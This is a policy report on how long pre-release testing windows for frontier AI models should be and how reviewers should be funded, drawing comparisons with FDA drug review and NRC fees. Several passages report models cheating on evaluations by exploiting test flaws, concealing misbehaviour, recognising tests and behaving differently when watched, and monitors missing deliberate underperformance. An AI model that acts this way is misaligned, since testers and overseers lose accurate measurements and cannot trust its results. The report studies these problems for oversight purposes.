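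The 1997 change offers another way to test whether haste or difficulty explains the risk. If haste explains it, the riskiest approvals should have moved from around month 12 to around month 10 along with the goal. If difficulty explains it, drugs that take 12 months to review should have stayed risky. The published safety results combine both periods, so they don't show which happened.

Carpenter and colleagues matched drugs approved just before a deadline with drugs approved at the same point in a review before 1992, when there were no deadlines. The results agreed with their main finding. This is probably their best evidence against the harder-cases explanation, though detection of side effects improved between the two periods.

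A regulator could settle the question by choosing applications at random, giving their reviewers two more months, and comparing the drugs' safety records years later with those of the other drugs. Without such an experiment, researchers can look for delays or crowding unrelated to the drug itself. For example, a drug whose goal date happens to fall in a crowded week gets less attention, however easy or hard it is to review.

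Cohen and colleagues came close to this. They used American application dates to identify drugs due for a decision in December, and found that these had no more adverse effects than others. They took this as evidence that companies were not timing applications to get a lax review. But the result also weakens their explanation. If December haste is harmful, drugs due in December should have somewhat more adverse effects, since more of them would be approved in a rush. The test may be too weak to detect this, because many drugs are approved in a different month from the one in which they were due.

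The bunching of decisions around deadlines is well established. Formal deadlines seem more likely than not to worsen safety, but the effect is probably smaller than the odds ratios in the 2012 paper, which are based on a small number of bad outcomes.

### What bunching would look like in AI testing

Drug reviewers can finish early, which let Carpenter compare early approvals with last-minute ones. AI testers usually have no reason to finish early, so almost every test would end at its deadline. Any evidence of haste would therefore have to come from what happens during the test.

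Academic peer reviews can bunch heavily before a deadline. *Predicting the scale limits of social mechanisms in agent societies* (2026) reports that, at a large machine-learning conference, about 61% of the on-time reviews arrived in the last 72 hours, about 4.5 times the share expected at an even pace. The reviewers were presumably fitting the work around other jobs, so full-time AI testers would probably bunch their work less.

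In the earlier example of a 20-day testing window, setup and the write-up left testers 14 days for tests. At an even pace, about 21% of their findings would come in the last three days of testing. A much higher share would mean the developer hears about more of the problems when it has the least time to fix them. Testers in a hurry might also drop planned tests or repeat each task fewer times towards the end.

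Findings that come late in a review would not by themselves prove that it was rushed. Testers get better at breaking a model as they learn how it behaves, and long tasks finish late even when they start early.

Release dates can bunch too. Mythos 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra came out two days apart, so a body testing both before release would have had to split its staff between them. Researchers could use this kind of overlap to compare models tested in crowded weeks with models tested in quiet ones, because a rival's release date has little to do with how hard a model is to test.

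To do that, they would need a few records for each model:

- the date the testers received each version, and the dates on which tests started and ended
- the date of each serious finding and of the final report
- the tests that the testers planned but did not run
- the number of staff, and the other models they were testing at the time
- the serious flaws that came to light after release, with dates

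Testers could publish most of the dates without revealing classified results or showing anyone how to misuse a model. CAISI and AISI have so far included few of these dates in their public descriptions of tests.

Even with these records, there would be too few models to give a quick answer. Reliably detecting a difference as large as the one in Carpenter's corrected data, 15% against 5%, takes about 140 cases in each group. At about two evaluations a month, CAISI would need more than 11 years to fill both groups. Counting the serious flaws in each model, instead of recording only whether it had any, would give an answer sooner.

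Cohen and colleagues suggested that regulators re-examine drugs approved in a rush before they go on sale, and AI testers could do something similar. CAISI's agreements already let it study models after release. It could pick some models at random, test them for two more weeks, and record every serious flaw its first report had missed. Random selection would keep it from choosing only the models it was already worried about. Haste would be the likely cause if the missed flaws turned up mainly in models tested during crowded weeks, but if they were just as common after quiet weeks, the models were probably too hard to test in the time available.

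## How long should a testing window for AI be?

For a model much more capable than its predecessors, testers probably need about four weeks of access before release, and the developer then needs another week or two to fix what they find. This estimate rests mostly on testers' own accounts of work they left undone. The dates of their findings would be better evidence, but few are public.

### Reading a file and running the tests

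AI testers must run many of their own tests inside the testing window. If the FDA likewise had to run a drug's trials during its 10-month review, it could not finish a study that follows heart patients for two years before the goal date.

The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body for AI developers, distinguishes two kinds of outside assessment. In a confirmatory assessment, outsiders examine how a developer ran its own tests and whether the results support its conclusions. In a robustness assessment, they run new tests using independent methods. Drug review is mostly confirmatory, while AI testers often do both kinds of assessment in one testing window. OpenAI describes its arrangement with outside laboratories as open-ended testing in which each team uses its own methods.

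AI testing could work more like drug review if developers had to submit their test results, methods and transcripts before the testing window opened. The AI Now Institute (2024), a policy research group, credits the FDA with expanding public knowledge of how drugs work by making companies invest in research and documentation. With the developer's evidence already in hand, testers could check the routine results in a few days and spend the remaining time on what the developer had missed.

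Such a file would still be weaker evidence than a drug application. Drug companies and the FDA have decades of practice with clinical trials and usually agree in advance on what a complete application contains. AI developers mostly choose their own tests, and even experienced outside testers sometimes fail to get a usable result.

*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, an essay opposing approval before release, argues that delaying a frontier model could do more harm than delaying a treatment, because it could slow progress across the whole economy. Large companies can also afford lawyers and late launches, while startups, university labs and open-source developers cannot.

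Both points are strongest against an approval process with no fixed end. A window that closes on a known date limits the delay, and a rule covering only the most capable models exempts most small developers. But a filing requirement could hide some of the delay, because a company may also be waiting while it prepares its file, before the clock starts.

### What fills the days

METR published a dated log of its two-week test of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model that OpenAI released in November 2025.

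| November 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 4th | METR got access to an early version |
| 5th | METR got access to that version's written reasoning and sent OpenAI a list of questions |
| 7th | METR got a newer version |
| 10th | OpenAI answered the most critical questions |
| 11th | OpenAI told METR that the newer version was final |
| 12th | OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected this version and that METR should ideally repeat its tests |
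| 14th | METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report |

METR collected most of its published results after the warning on the 12th, eight days after it first got access. The earlier work was still useful for learning how the model behaved and checking that METR's software ran properly, but two weeks of access produced much less than two weeks of usable testing.

#### Drawing out a model's full ability

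A model's score depends on its scaffold, the software that lets it use tools and keeps it working through a long task. A poor scaffold can lead testers to underestimate the model. METR tried two alternatives to its usual scaffold on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and both seemed to do worse, but it did not have time for a like-for-like comparison.

According to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026), testers with three weeks or less can usually find obvious weaknesses using existing tools, but lack the time to design new methods, build scaffolds for a particular model or repeat failed tests.

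#### Long tasks and expert judgement

METR gave GPT-5.1-Codex-Max two software projects that would each take a skilled programmer more than 20 hours. The model failed all five attempts at each, including runs on an early version, and METR scored the work by hand. By June 2026, METR (2026) reported that agents were recreating complex programs, without seeing the original code, in tasks that would take people weeks. Testers need harder tasks to find the limits of such models, and these take longer to write and mark.

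Experts also have to decide which successes count. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, at which the model succeeds half the time. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max sometimes cheated, for example by exploiting a flaw in the test instead of solving the task. Counting those attempts as failures gave a time horizon of about 2 hours 40 minutes, and counting them as successes raised it to about 3 hours 50 minutes. METR's conclusions were the same either way.

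Seven months later, the same choice made the measurement useless. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with its standard scaffold. Counting the cheating as failure gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours, while counting it as success gave more than 270 hours, or nearly seven weeks of full-time work (Transformer, *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*). Excluding the attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours, with a range from 13 to 11,400. METR trusted none of these figures, and instead used other benchmarks and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far beyond its rivals. Extra days would have helped only if METR had used them to write tasks that were harder to cheat on.

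#### Safeguards, reports and repairs

Testers can start on safeguards before the developer has finished them. According to eWeek, Anthropic said in September 2025 that government researchers had worked with its systems at several stages of development, including early safeguards, and that their findings had led to changes. Testers who start early also have to check the final safeguards.

Developers also need time to review reports. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's posts on both models, though METR said the review was meant to protect confidential information and had not changed its conclusions. METR published its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max five days after sending OpenAI the preliminary version.

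None of these steps includes repairs. In the earlier example of a 20-day window, testers spent three business days on setup, 14 on tests and three on the write-up. If the developer then took five days to fix the worst problems and the testers took five more to check the fixes, the total for these invented numbers would be 30 business days, or six weeks. That is longer than the executive order's window and slightly shorter than the 45 days in the AI Safety Board bill.

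The figure of 20 business days before repairs has some support. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI describes at least that long as appropriate for most evaluations. Testers often need at least 20 business days for substantially novel systems, according to AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluations quoted in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a compilation of public records made partly with an AI model. The executive order's maximum of about 21 business days is close to the European minimum.

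### How much time automation saves

Testers already use AI to read other models' work. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) says that automated review of GPT-5's reasoning caught many cases of cheating and helped show that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR used a monitor built on GPT-5 to search 385 runs for cheating. The monitor flagged 27 of them, so people had to read only 7% of the runs closely, and they found 14 real cases.

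A monitor also misses things. METR's monitor caught 95% of the known cheating in a set of earlier examples, but only 79% of artificial examples of a model reasoning about deliberate underperformance. Adding more runs does not help with behavior the monitor consistently misses, and a monitor trained with the same methods as the model it checks could miss the same things repeatedly. METR expected that extending its approach to more capable models would take considerable work.

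Faster computers and better monitors shorten only part of a test. If eight of the 20 business days go to running tasks and reading transcripts, and automation makes that work four times as fast, those eight days become two and the window falls to 14. Even instant testing would leave 12 days of setup, judgement and writing, unless AI can take over some of that work too. These numbers are also invented, but automation may be more useful for running more tests in the same window than for making the window much shorter.

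### Doubts that more days do not remove

Some models behave differently when they detect a test. According to *Claude Opus 4.6*, a commentary on Anthropic's system card for that model, Opus 4.6 could often tell a test from real use even when its written reasoning did not mention this. When researchers suppressed this awareness, some kinds of misaligned behaviour became modestly more common. Running the same recognisable test for a month instead of a week measures more precisely how the model behaves when it recognises a test.

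Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, gave no formal assessment of Opus 4.6 because it expected the necessary experiments to take a significant amount of time to develop. A longer testing window could have helped, but it would probably have had to be longer than any current one. It is better to develop such tests between releases, so that they are ready when a model arrives.

METR found a related problem in its work on GPT-5.6 Sol. The model cheated and concealed misbehaviour, but METR took some comfort from how overt this behaviour was, because OpenAI had noticed and reported the incidents. If a later model misbehaved much less, testers could not easily tell whether it had improved or had learned to avoid detection. METR believes traditional pre-release testing cannot settle that question, because doing so requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

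A test can also have too few difficult questions to measure a model precisely. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* measured how well the model solves problems without writing out its reasoning. GPT-6 Astra scored close to the maximum, so the estimate of its time horizon ranged from eight minutes to an hour. Repeating the same questions for another month would not narrow that range much.

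### A worked example

Testers tend to find the easiest problems first, and each extra week usually turns up fewer. A simple model of this gives the share of serious problems that testers find by day *t* as

1 − e^(−t/τ)

where τ, the Greek letter tau, is the average number of days it takes to find a problem. By day τ testers have found 63% of the problems. The values of τ below are invented, and the days count only testing.

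| Days of testing | Share found if τ = 10 days | Share found if τ = 40 days |
|---|---|---|
| 21 | 88% | 41% |
| 30 | 95% | 53% |
| 45 | 99% | 68% |

Extending the window from 30 days to 45 adds four percentage points if τ is 10 days, but 15 points if τ is 40 days. People who disagree about whether 30 days is enough may be disagreeing about τ.

The best length also depends on the cost of delay. Let *K* be the value of finding and fixing every serious problem before release, measured in days of delay. If *K* is 200, preventing all the problems is worth as much as avoiding a 200-day delay. Each further day of testing is then worth (K/τ) × e^(−t/τ) days of delay, and testing should stop when that value falls to one. This gives a best length of

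τ × ln(K/τ)

With *K* at 200, the best length is 30 days if τ is 10, and 64 days if τ is 40. If the loss from each day of delay doubles, *K* drops to 100 and the best lengths become 23 and 37 days.

The best length doesn't keep rising with τ. When *K* and τ are both 200, the first day of testing is worth only as much as the delay it causes, so a window isn't worthwhile. Testing that finds almost nothing is a poor reason to hold back a model, however serious the model's problems might be. The remedy would be better tests, which lower τ.

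People disagree widely about *K*. Someone who expects a frontier model to speed up the whole economy will put it low, while someone worried about help with biological weapons will put it high. But the best length depends on the logarithm of *K*, so a tenfold difference in *K* changes it by only 2.3 times τ, which is 23 days if τ is 10 days and 92 days if τ is 40. If tests are quick, people who disagree sharply about the risks of AI could still settle on fairly similar windows.

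This calculation assumes that the developer fixes every problem the testers find, and that the tests can find every problem given enough time. If a fifth of the problems appeared only when the model believed nobody was testing it, testers could never find more than 80% of all problems. With τ at 10 days, they would find 76% in 30 days and 79% in 45.

### Estimating τ from the dates of findings

If testers record the day on which they find each serious problem, the average of those days gives an estimate of τ. Findings that cluster early suggest that few problems remain. Findings that arrive at an even pace until the last day suggest that the testers have barely started. For a test lasting *T* days, the simple model predicts that the average finding comes on day

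τ − T/(e^(T/τ) − 1)

Suppose testers find 12 serious problems in 20 days, on average on day 7. The estimated τ is then about 10.5 days, which implies that they have found about 85% of the problems and roughly two remain. If the average were day 9 instead, τ would be about 33 days and roughly 14 problems would remain.

With only 12 findings, chance could easily shift the average by a day and a half. A single test therefore can't show whether two or 14 problems remain. Four similar models with 12 findings each would halve that error, so testing bodies would have to pool results across models, and perhaps across agencies. Pooling works only if the models and the tests are similar enough to share one τ.

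Problems also vary in difficulty. If a model had 14 easy problems that each took five days to find on average, and six hard ones that each took 60, testers would find about 13 problems in the first 10 days and only three more in the next 20. The slowdown would make testing look nearly complete, but about four problems would remain, nearly all of them hard. If the hard problems are also the most dangerous, a window based on τ estimated from the early findings would be too short.

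Two teams testing the same model separately can estimate how many problems remain, which provides a check that does not depend on dates. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way, by marking the fish from one catch and counting how many turn up in a second. If one team finds 10 problems, another finds eight, and four are the same, the estimated total is 10 × 8 ÷ 4, or 20. The teams have found 14 between them, so about six remain. This is a reason for CAISI and AISI to test the same model separately before they compare notes. If both used the same methods, they would tend to find the same problems, and the estimate would be too low.

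Neither method can count problems that no test can find. Flaws discovered after release could help estimate the number of such problems, especially if testers check whether a longer test of the same kind would have found those flaws.

### Fixed, flexible and tiered windows

A fixed window is easy to plan around, and developers may be more willing to accept one. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) found that a fixed period makes evaluators working inside a developer's offices more likely to run out of time, and may discourage them from following up something unexpected. When METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, investigated the Hugging Face break-in at OpenAI, they planned for two days and needed six. OpenAI agreed to two more visits so that the investigators could clarify questions and address gaps in earlier drafts.

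A flexible window ends when testers have met criteria set in advance, with a maximum length to protect the developer. Requiring testers to finish a list of planned tests and follow up every serious finding would be better than stopping after a week without a serious finding, which is weak evidence that no serious problems remain. If one remains and τ, the average time to find it, is 10 days, testers have about an even chance of missing it for a whole week. If τ is 40 days, that chance is 84%.

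Tiered windows give larger changes more time, as the FDA's goals for drugs already do. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues propose tiers for how deeply testers can examine a model. For a minor update, sending the model questions and reading its answers may be enough. A significant jump in ability would justify some access to the model's internal workings, and a step change would justify full access.

Testing time could be tiered in the same way, with perhaps five business days for a minor update and 20 for a significant jump, plus time for repairs. A testing body that gave every AI update the full window could fall behind, as the FDA would if it treated every manufacturing change as a new drug. Tiers would also focus scarce testers on the models most likely to surprise them.

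A regulator would have to choose a model's tier before the test results come in. METR at first defined a small improvement as a gain no larger than the one from OpenAI's o3 to GPT-5. It later decided that inputs such as elapsed time and computing power would be a better basis, because a definition based on results is circular. A regulator could use inputs to set a provisional tier, then move the model to a higher one if a few days of screening showed an unexpectedly large improvement.

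### Rolling access

Testers could also start long before the developer sets a release date. Under rolling access, they would examine versions of a model throughout its development and use the final window mainly to confirm their earlier findings. They would do the setup once, and could design new tests without the pressure of an approaching launch.

Regulators in other industries use continuous assessment. The NRC stations at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear plant, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a US bank regulator, keeps examiners at the largest banks. Charnock, Williams and colleagues favour continuous assessment for AI because developers' systems change so quickly. They also note drawbacks, including a permanent demand for staff and the risk that evaluators become too close to the company. Having off-site colleagues review the findings could reduce that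 risk.

METR has partly moved from assessing individual models to assessing several developers at once. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in a single assessment from 16 February to 16 March, using the most capable models each had internally at the time. According to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, it ran a second such exercise from August to October. The same page lists six reports on individual models made with developers' cooperation in 2025, but only two in 2026.

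A developer has less reason to rush an assessment that follows a regular schedule rather than a launch date, but such an assessment can miss a model released just after it ends. Combining regular assessments, which build knowledge, with a short testing window before each important release would cover that gap. *Frontier AI Auditing (2026)* describes a similar range in its four levels of assurance, from time-limited audits to continuous checks meant to withstand deception.

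### When versions change every week

A drug's ingredients stay the same during a review unless the company files an amendment, but a developer may produce a new version of a model every week. If each new version restarted a 20-day window, testing would never end, but if none did, a developer could get a weak early version tested and then release a much stronger one.

annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, a post on the LessWrong forum, offers a rule that avoids much of this. The post proposes a minimum wait, starting at 10 days and possibly rising to 90, before a developer uses a new version internally for anything except safety testing. The developer would file a hash, a short fingerprint of the model's exact weights, with an auditor, and the wait would start from that filing. The rule would apply once a version was substantially more capable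 than the last model to complete its wait.

Whether a new version is compared with the last tested model or with the version before it can determine whether it is tested again. Suppose a model scores 60 on an ability test when it completes its testing window, each weekly version adds two points, and a gain of 10 points triggers a new window. If each version is compared with the last tested model, the fifth new version reaches 70 and triggers a new window. If each is compared with the previous week's version, the gain is never more than two points, and the score could rise from 60 to 100 without triggering another window.

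A model may also need retesting for reasons other than its ability. The same weights can become more dangerous if the developer adds new tools, allows more computing power for each answer or loosens safeguards. Charnock, Williams and colleagues list changes like these as possible triggers for a new assessment, along with serious incidents and failed safety controls. Only the developer can see many of these changes, so the rule would have to require developers to report them.

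Urgent repairs need an exception. Under the LessWrong proposal, an auditor could let a developer use one named version early to respond to a specific emergency, and a standards body or legislature would later confirm or cancel the permission. A public rule could treat a patch for a dangerous flaw the same way, with testing after release.

For ordinary releases, testers could do most of their work on an earlier version that resembles the final one. The AI Security Institute considered testing such "proxy" models but said that how to define similarity is an open scientific question. Testers could check similarity in practice by repeating a core set of tests on the final version during the last five business days and comparing the scores. METR's experience with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max suggests this is feasible, since METR had a preliminary report ready two days after OpenAI warned it about the bug.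 If the scores differed by more than chance would explain, the testers would get more time, as a major amendment extends an FDA review.

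## Who pays the reviewers, and does it matter?

Companies pay for most of the FDA's drug reviews and most of the NRC's budget, while taxpayers pay for government testing of AI. The source of the money matters, but the size of the budget and who can cut it off probably matter more. The fees that pay for thousands of FDA reviewers also give drug companies a say in the agency's goals. CAISI doesn't depend on AI developers for money, but it has a tiny budget and little protection from the White House.

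### Drug and device fees

A company that applies to sell a new drug in fiscal year 2027, which began on 1 October 2026, owes $4,600,753 if the application needs clinical data and half as much if it doesn't. FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments* lists an annual fee of $416,857 for each approved product. Each strength of a drug counts as a separate product, up to five per application, so within six years the maker of a drug sold in two strengths pays more in annual fees than it paid to apply.

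The FDA chooses its fees to meet a revenue target set by a formula in law. It aims to raise 80% from annual fees and 20% from application fees, and it pools the money, so no company pays directly for its own review. Many applicants pay nothing. In the 2025 fiscal year, waivers and exemptions, mostly for rare-disease drugs, removed about 43% of the application fees that companies would otherwise have owed.

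User fees covered 77% of the $1.76 billion that the FDA spent on drug review in fiscal year 2025, according to FDA's *Financial Report to Congress, Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments, FY 2025*. Taxes covered the other $399 million. Between 2021 and 2025, spending from fees rose by 23% and spending from taxes by only 2%.

Congress meant the fees to add to tax funding, so the FDA may use them only if it also spends at least as much tax money on drug review as it did in 1997, adjusted for inflation. That minimum was $288 million in 2025. It does not rise with the number or difficulty of applications, so the companies' share of the funding can keep growing without breaking the rule.

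Device fees are lower. RAPS's *FDA unveils FY 2027 user fee rates* gives $636,732 for a novel high-risk device and $28,653 for a 510(k). Small companies pay a quarter of those amounts.

The current five-year law on drug fees expires on 30 September 2027. The FDA and industry negotiate the fees and review goals together, and they spent more than a year on the next agreement, according to the law firm Akin Gump's summary, *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward* (2026). The FDA published the proposal in August 2026, took comments until 16 October and must send its recommendations to Congress by 15 January 2027. The proposal would cut the programme's base revenue by a net $48.3 million and halve the application fee for a company that runs at least one new early-stage trial in the United States.

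### Reactor fees by the hour

The NRC bills reactor applicants for its reviewers' time at a standard rate of $337 an hour, up from $318 a year earlier. Applicants with advanced designs pay a reduced rate of $154 an hour, the NRC announced. A 10,000-hour review would cost $3.37 million at the standard rate or $1.54 million at the reduced one.

The NRC gains little from slow reviews, even though it bills applicants by the hour. By law it must recover roughly its whole budget from fees, apart from certain excluded activities, which left $818.8 million to collect in the 2026 fiscal year. The NRC expects $188.2 million of that to come from applicants and other users of specific services, and the rest from annual charges on existing plants and other licence holders (*Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026*, 2026). If a review takes longer, the applicant pays more and the licence holders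 pay less, while the NRC's total stays about the same. The NRC now also caps the bill for some reviews, partly to enforce its deadlines.

The hourly rate applicants pay can rise when reviewers leave. The NRC attributed this year's increase mainly to having about 121 fewer staff in direct regulatory work, largely because of resignations. Its overheads are now spread over fewer hours.

If an AI testing body charged the same way, ten testers working eight hours a day for 20 business days would bill 1,600 hours. At $337 an hour, that comes to $539,200, or about an eighth of a drug application fee. A frontier developer could easily afford this, but the fee would not cover writing new tests between releases. The NRC gets less than a quarter of its fee income from specific services, and an AI testing body would probably also need a steady source of money.

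### What taxpayers spend on AI testing

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, puts CAISI's funding for the 2026 fiscal year at about $15 million, counting its regular $10 million and half of a two-year loan from a federal technology fund. AISI gets roughly $80 million a year, and the FDA spends about 175 times CAISI's regular budget on drug review. IFP estimates that one technical specialist costs $350,000 a year, including overheads, so $10 million would pay for about 28 people and leave nothing for computing or contractors.

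The White House asked for $27 million for CAISI for the 2027 fiscal year. IFP estimates that CAISI could run basic evaluations on $26 million, but would need $84 million to do everything the administration's AI Action Plan assigns to it. Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsors a bill to write the center into law, thinks it likely needs close to $100 million, according to FedScoop. The House Science Committee approved his bill on 25 June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would authorise funding, but Congress would still have to provide the money in a separate spending law.

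Federal pay limits make hiring harder. The top salary on the ordinary federal scale in Washington was $195,200 in 2025. IFP thinks CAISI would have to pay senior researchers more than that to compete with AI companies, and special NIST hiring rules would allow it to. The people best qualified to test a frontier model have often worked for a company that makes one, as had Collin Burns, who came from Anthropic and was director for four days.

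His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026 after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head (Bennet 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). Raman was still doing both jobs in November. A center that changes leaders this often will struggle to negotiate longer testing windows, whatever its budget.

Developers already pay for part of the testing, because a model that testers use through an API runs on the developer's computers. This lets the developer limit the number of attempts as well as the number of days. Warner's S.5061 would move the computing cost to the NSA.

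### Do fees make a regulator serve the companies?

Critics of user fees argue that a regulator will come to treat the companies that pay it as its customers. Defenders reply that without the fees the agency would have too few reviewers, so reviews would take longer and the remaining staff would have to rely more on the companies' own tests.

The FDA's fee structure gives it little reason to favour any one application. A company pays when it applies and gets no refund if reviewers turn the drug down. An approval brings in annual fees for years, but the revenue target is fixed in advance, so more products mostly mean a lower fee for each. The agency still refuses many drugs in the first review cycle.

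The companies have much more influence over the five-year agreement. Negotiators needed 127 sessions to write the latest one, according to Orelli (2026), in *BIO 2026*. Patient and consumer groups had seven consultation meetings. The last, on 20 May 2026, lasted half an hour, and the FDA (2026) used it to confirm that the talks with industry were over. At the previous meeting, the groups had raised concerns about public health outcomes, transparency and independent researchers' access to data, according to the FDA's summary.

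Companies can also change the terms. The FDA wanted a $10 million penalty for companies that ran their first human trials overseas. BioCentury's *Industry shifts FDA from punitive to reward-based America First PDUFA policy* (2026) reported that industry got this replaced with a $2 million fee cut for running them in the United States. Eglovitch reported that in February, industry negotiators also asked why payroll spending from fees had gone up despite the layoffs. It rose by about 6% in the 2025 fiscal year.

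None of this shows that the FDA approved a drug it should have refused. The concession was about where companies run trials, and companies that pay most of a budget could reasonably ask about payroll. Their influence over review goals is more worrying. If approvals made just before a deadline really are riskier, as Carpenter and his colleagues found, the deadlines in the fee agreements could harm patients even if every reviewer were impartial.

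The evidence that money speeds up reviews is better. Carpenter and his colleagues found that approvals came faster when the FDA had more staff. ITIF, a technology policy think tank, warned in *Preserving PDUFA Is Critical for US Biopharmaceutical Innovation* (2025) that the 2025 layoffs could significantly disrupt drug reviews and safety monitoring. The drug centre's on-time record held up that year, so the agency may have had some spare capacity, or the damage may take longer to appear.

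It is harder to show that poorly funded reviewers rely more on a company's own tests. METR relied on Anthropic for most of its evidence about Mythos 5.1, but more money would not have given it longer access to the model. Money would help most with work done before reviewers get a model, such as building tests and the software to run them.

Tax funding does not guarantee independence either. In June 2026, the Office of Senator Budd (2026) sent two senior White House officials a letter about reports that someone had directed CAISI to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. Congress was still asking about this in August, according to the Associated Press report carried by ABC News, which also said that OpenAI had urged policymakers to give the center more money and support. A developer may want a stronger tester because a credible clean result helps it sell a model. But an administration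 that can silence testers can make a clean result worthless, even if no company has paid them.

### Fees during a shutdown

The FDA can collect fees only if Congress specifies the amount in that year's spending law. The federal government shut down on 1 October 2025 without such a law for the new fiscal year. Application fees are due on submission, so the FDA could not accept new applications that required a fee until the shutdown ended six weeks later.

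Reviews already under way were better protected. The FDA had about $335 million of fee money in reserve on 30 September 2025, enough for about 11.5 weeks. Companies could also submit applications that didn't need a fee, including most applications for rare diseases and resubmissions of drugs the agency had turned down.

A company that was ready to apply on 6 October would have had to wait more than five weeks. The FDA's on-time record would not show this delay, because the review clock starts only after an application arrives. The agency therefore still depended on Congress, even though company fees were paying for more than three-quarters of the work.

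CAISI has no fee reserve, so if a government shutdown came during a testing window, the review clock would keep running while the testers were furloughed, unless the government classed their work as essential.

### Five ways to pay for AI reviewers

Apart from the present arrangement, there are four main options, and they give control of the reviewer to different people.

| Option | Who chooses the reviewer | Who pays | Who can dismiss the reviewer |
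|---|---|---|---|
| Taxes, as for CAISI now | Government | Taxpayers | The administration, or Congress by cutting the budget |
| Auditors under licence | The developer, from a licensed list | The developer | The developer; the Commerce Department can revoke the licence |
| Industry-funded body | The body itself | Member companies | Its board, and perhaps a government supervisor |
| Federally funded research centres | Defense Department | Taxpayers | Defense Department |
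| Fees paid to government | Government | Developers, by law | The administration |

#### Auditors hired by developers

The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, would make developers hire their own assessors. A company that had taken in more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years would need an auditor to check every year whether it was following its own safety plan. Neither could have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay could not depend on the result.

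Companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to retain a verifier licensed by the Commerce Department. The verifier would report at least every six months and send each report to the government and the developer at the same time. That improves on current practice, in which OpenAI's legal and communications teams reviewed METR's posts before publication.

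The Commerce Department would have to revoke a verifier's licence if the models it had passed turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier had pointed out the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. A verifier would therefore have a strong reason to report what it found. Commerce could also order an extra assessment to check a verifier's results.

The bill's section on verifiers doesn't stop a developer from replacing a verifier it finds too strict. Few companies would meet the higher thresholds, so a verifier with three clients might lose a third of its income by upsetting one of them. The bill asks Congress's audit office to report every year on whether verifiers are independent of the industry, but those reports may come too late to prevent the damage. A simple improvement would be to set a minimum contract of several years and require Commerce's consent to end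 it early.

The verifiers would also take time to appear. Commerce would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and developers would then have up to a year from the first suitable licence to hire a verifier. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objected in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the market for verifiers would take years to set up, while the bill would override state laws immediately.

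#### A body funded by the industry

Leading AI companies have proposed a self-regulatory organisation modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), according to King & Spalding. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had reportedly discussed the idea with the companies by July 2026. FINRA is a private body that oversees US brokers, who pay for it. Most brokers have to join, and FINRA can fine or expel them. A federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises FINRA.

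A clear advantage of using a private body is that it could match industry salaries and hire quickly, without waiting for a spending law.

The comparison with brokers is weakest on the number of members. FINRA has thousands of member firms, so it can punish one without risking its budget. An AI body might have five or six large members, all competing with one another and each paying a sizeable share of the costs. A company could threaten to leave, or use the rules to slow down a rival. Congress could reduce both risks by making membership compulsory and giving a government agency the final say over the body's rules and budget, but then the agency would need its own AI experts.

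#### Federally funded research centres

Mingyan Liu's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) proposes using government-funded research centres run by outside institutions, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. Under Executive Order 14409, the NSA's director both sets the standard for a covered frontier model and decides which models meet it, and Liu objects that no outside expert can catch the agency's mistakes. Under the proposal, the Defense Department would name some of these centres as independent assessors, and federal agencies would keep the final decision.

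The centres don't depend on money from the developers, because their agreements with their sponsors restrict outside work. They already have secure buildings, technical staff and government contracts. They may also find it easier than a federal agency to pay well, because their staff are not civil servants.

The centres would be much less independent of the government, though, because the contracts that make them convenient also tie them to the agencies they would be checking. A centre that embarrassed the NSA might worry about its next contract, much as a commercial auditor worries about its next client. Liu accepts that another assessor would take extra time and resources but thinks this is manageable. The extra time could be a problem in a 30-day window unless the centres did most of their checking on the NSA's benchmarks before any model arrived.

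#### Fees paid to the government

A user fee for AI would give the government a larger budget and still let it choose the reviewer. The FRONTIER Act already includes a small fee, since it would require large developers to register each year and cover the cost of running the register. Congress could extend this fee to pay for testing.

The FDA can charge drug companies per application because they can't sell a new drug without applying. Testing under the executive order, by contrast, is voluntary, so a charge per test would reward developers who refused it. Every large developer should therefore owe the fee, whether or not it submits a model.

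If CAISI needed $84 million a year and the five developers with testing agreements split the cost equally, each would pay $16.8 million. A company at the FRONTIER Act's higher threshold spends at least $3.3 billion a year on AI development, so the fee would be at most about 0.5% of that spending, which makes cost a weak argument against the fee.

A stronger objection is that few companies would be paying. The FDA collected annual fees on 2,781 drug products in 2025, while here the loss of one developer would remove a fifth of the income. A larger reserve than the FDA's would help. IFP suggests a gentler way to use private money: a non-profit foundation attached to NIST that could take contributions from companies and philanthropies for fellowships and joint projects. But donors can stop giving at any time, so the foundation would be a poor way to pay for testing their own models.

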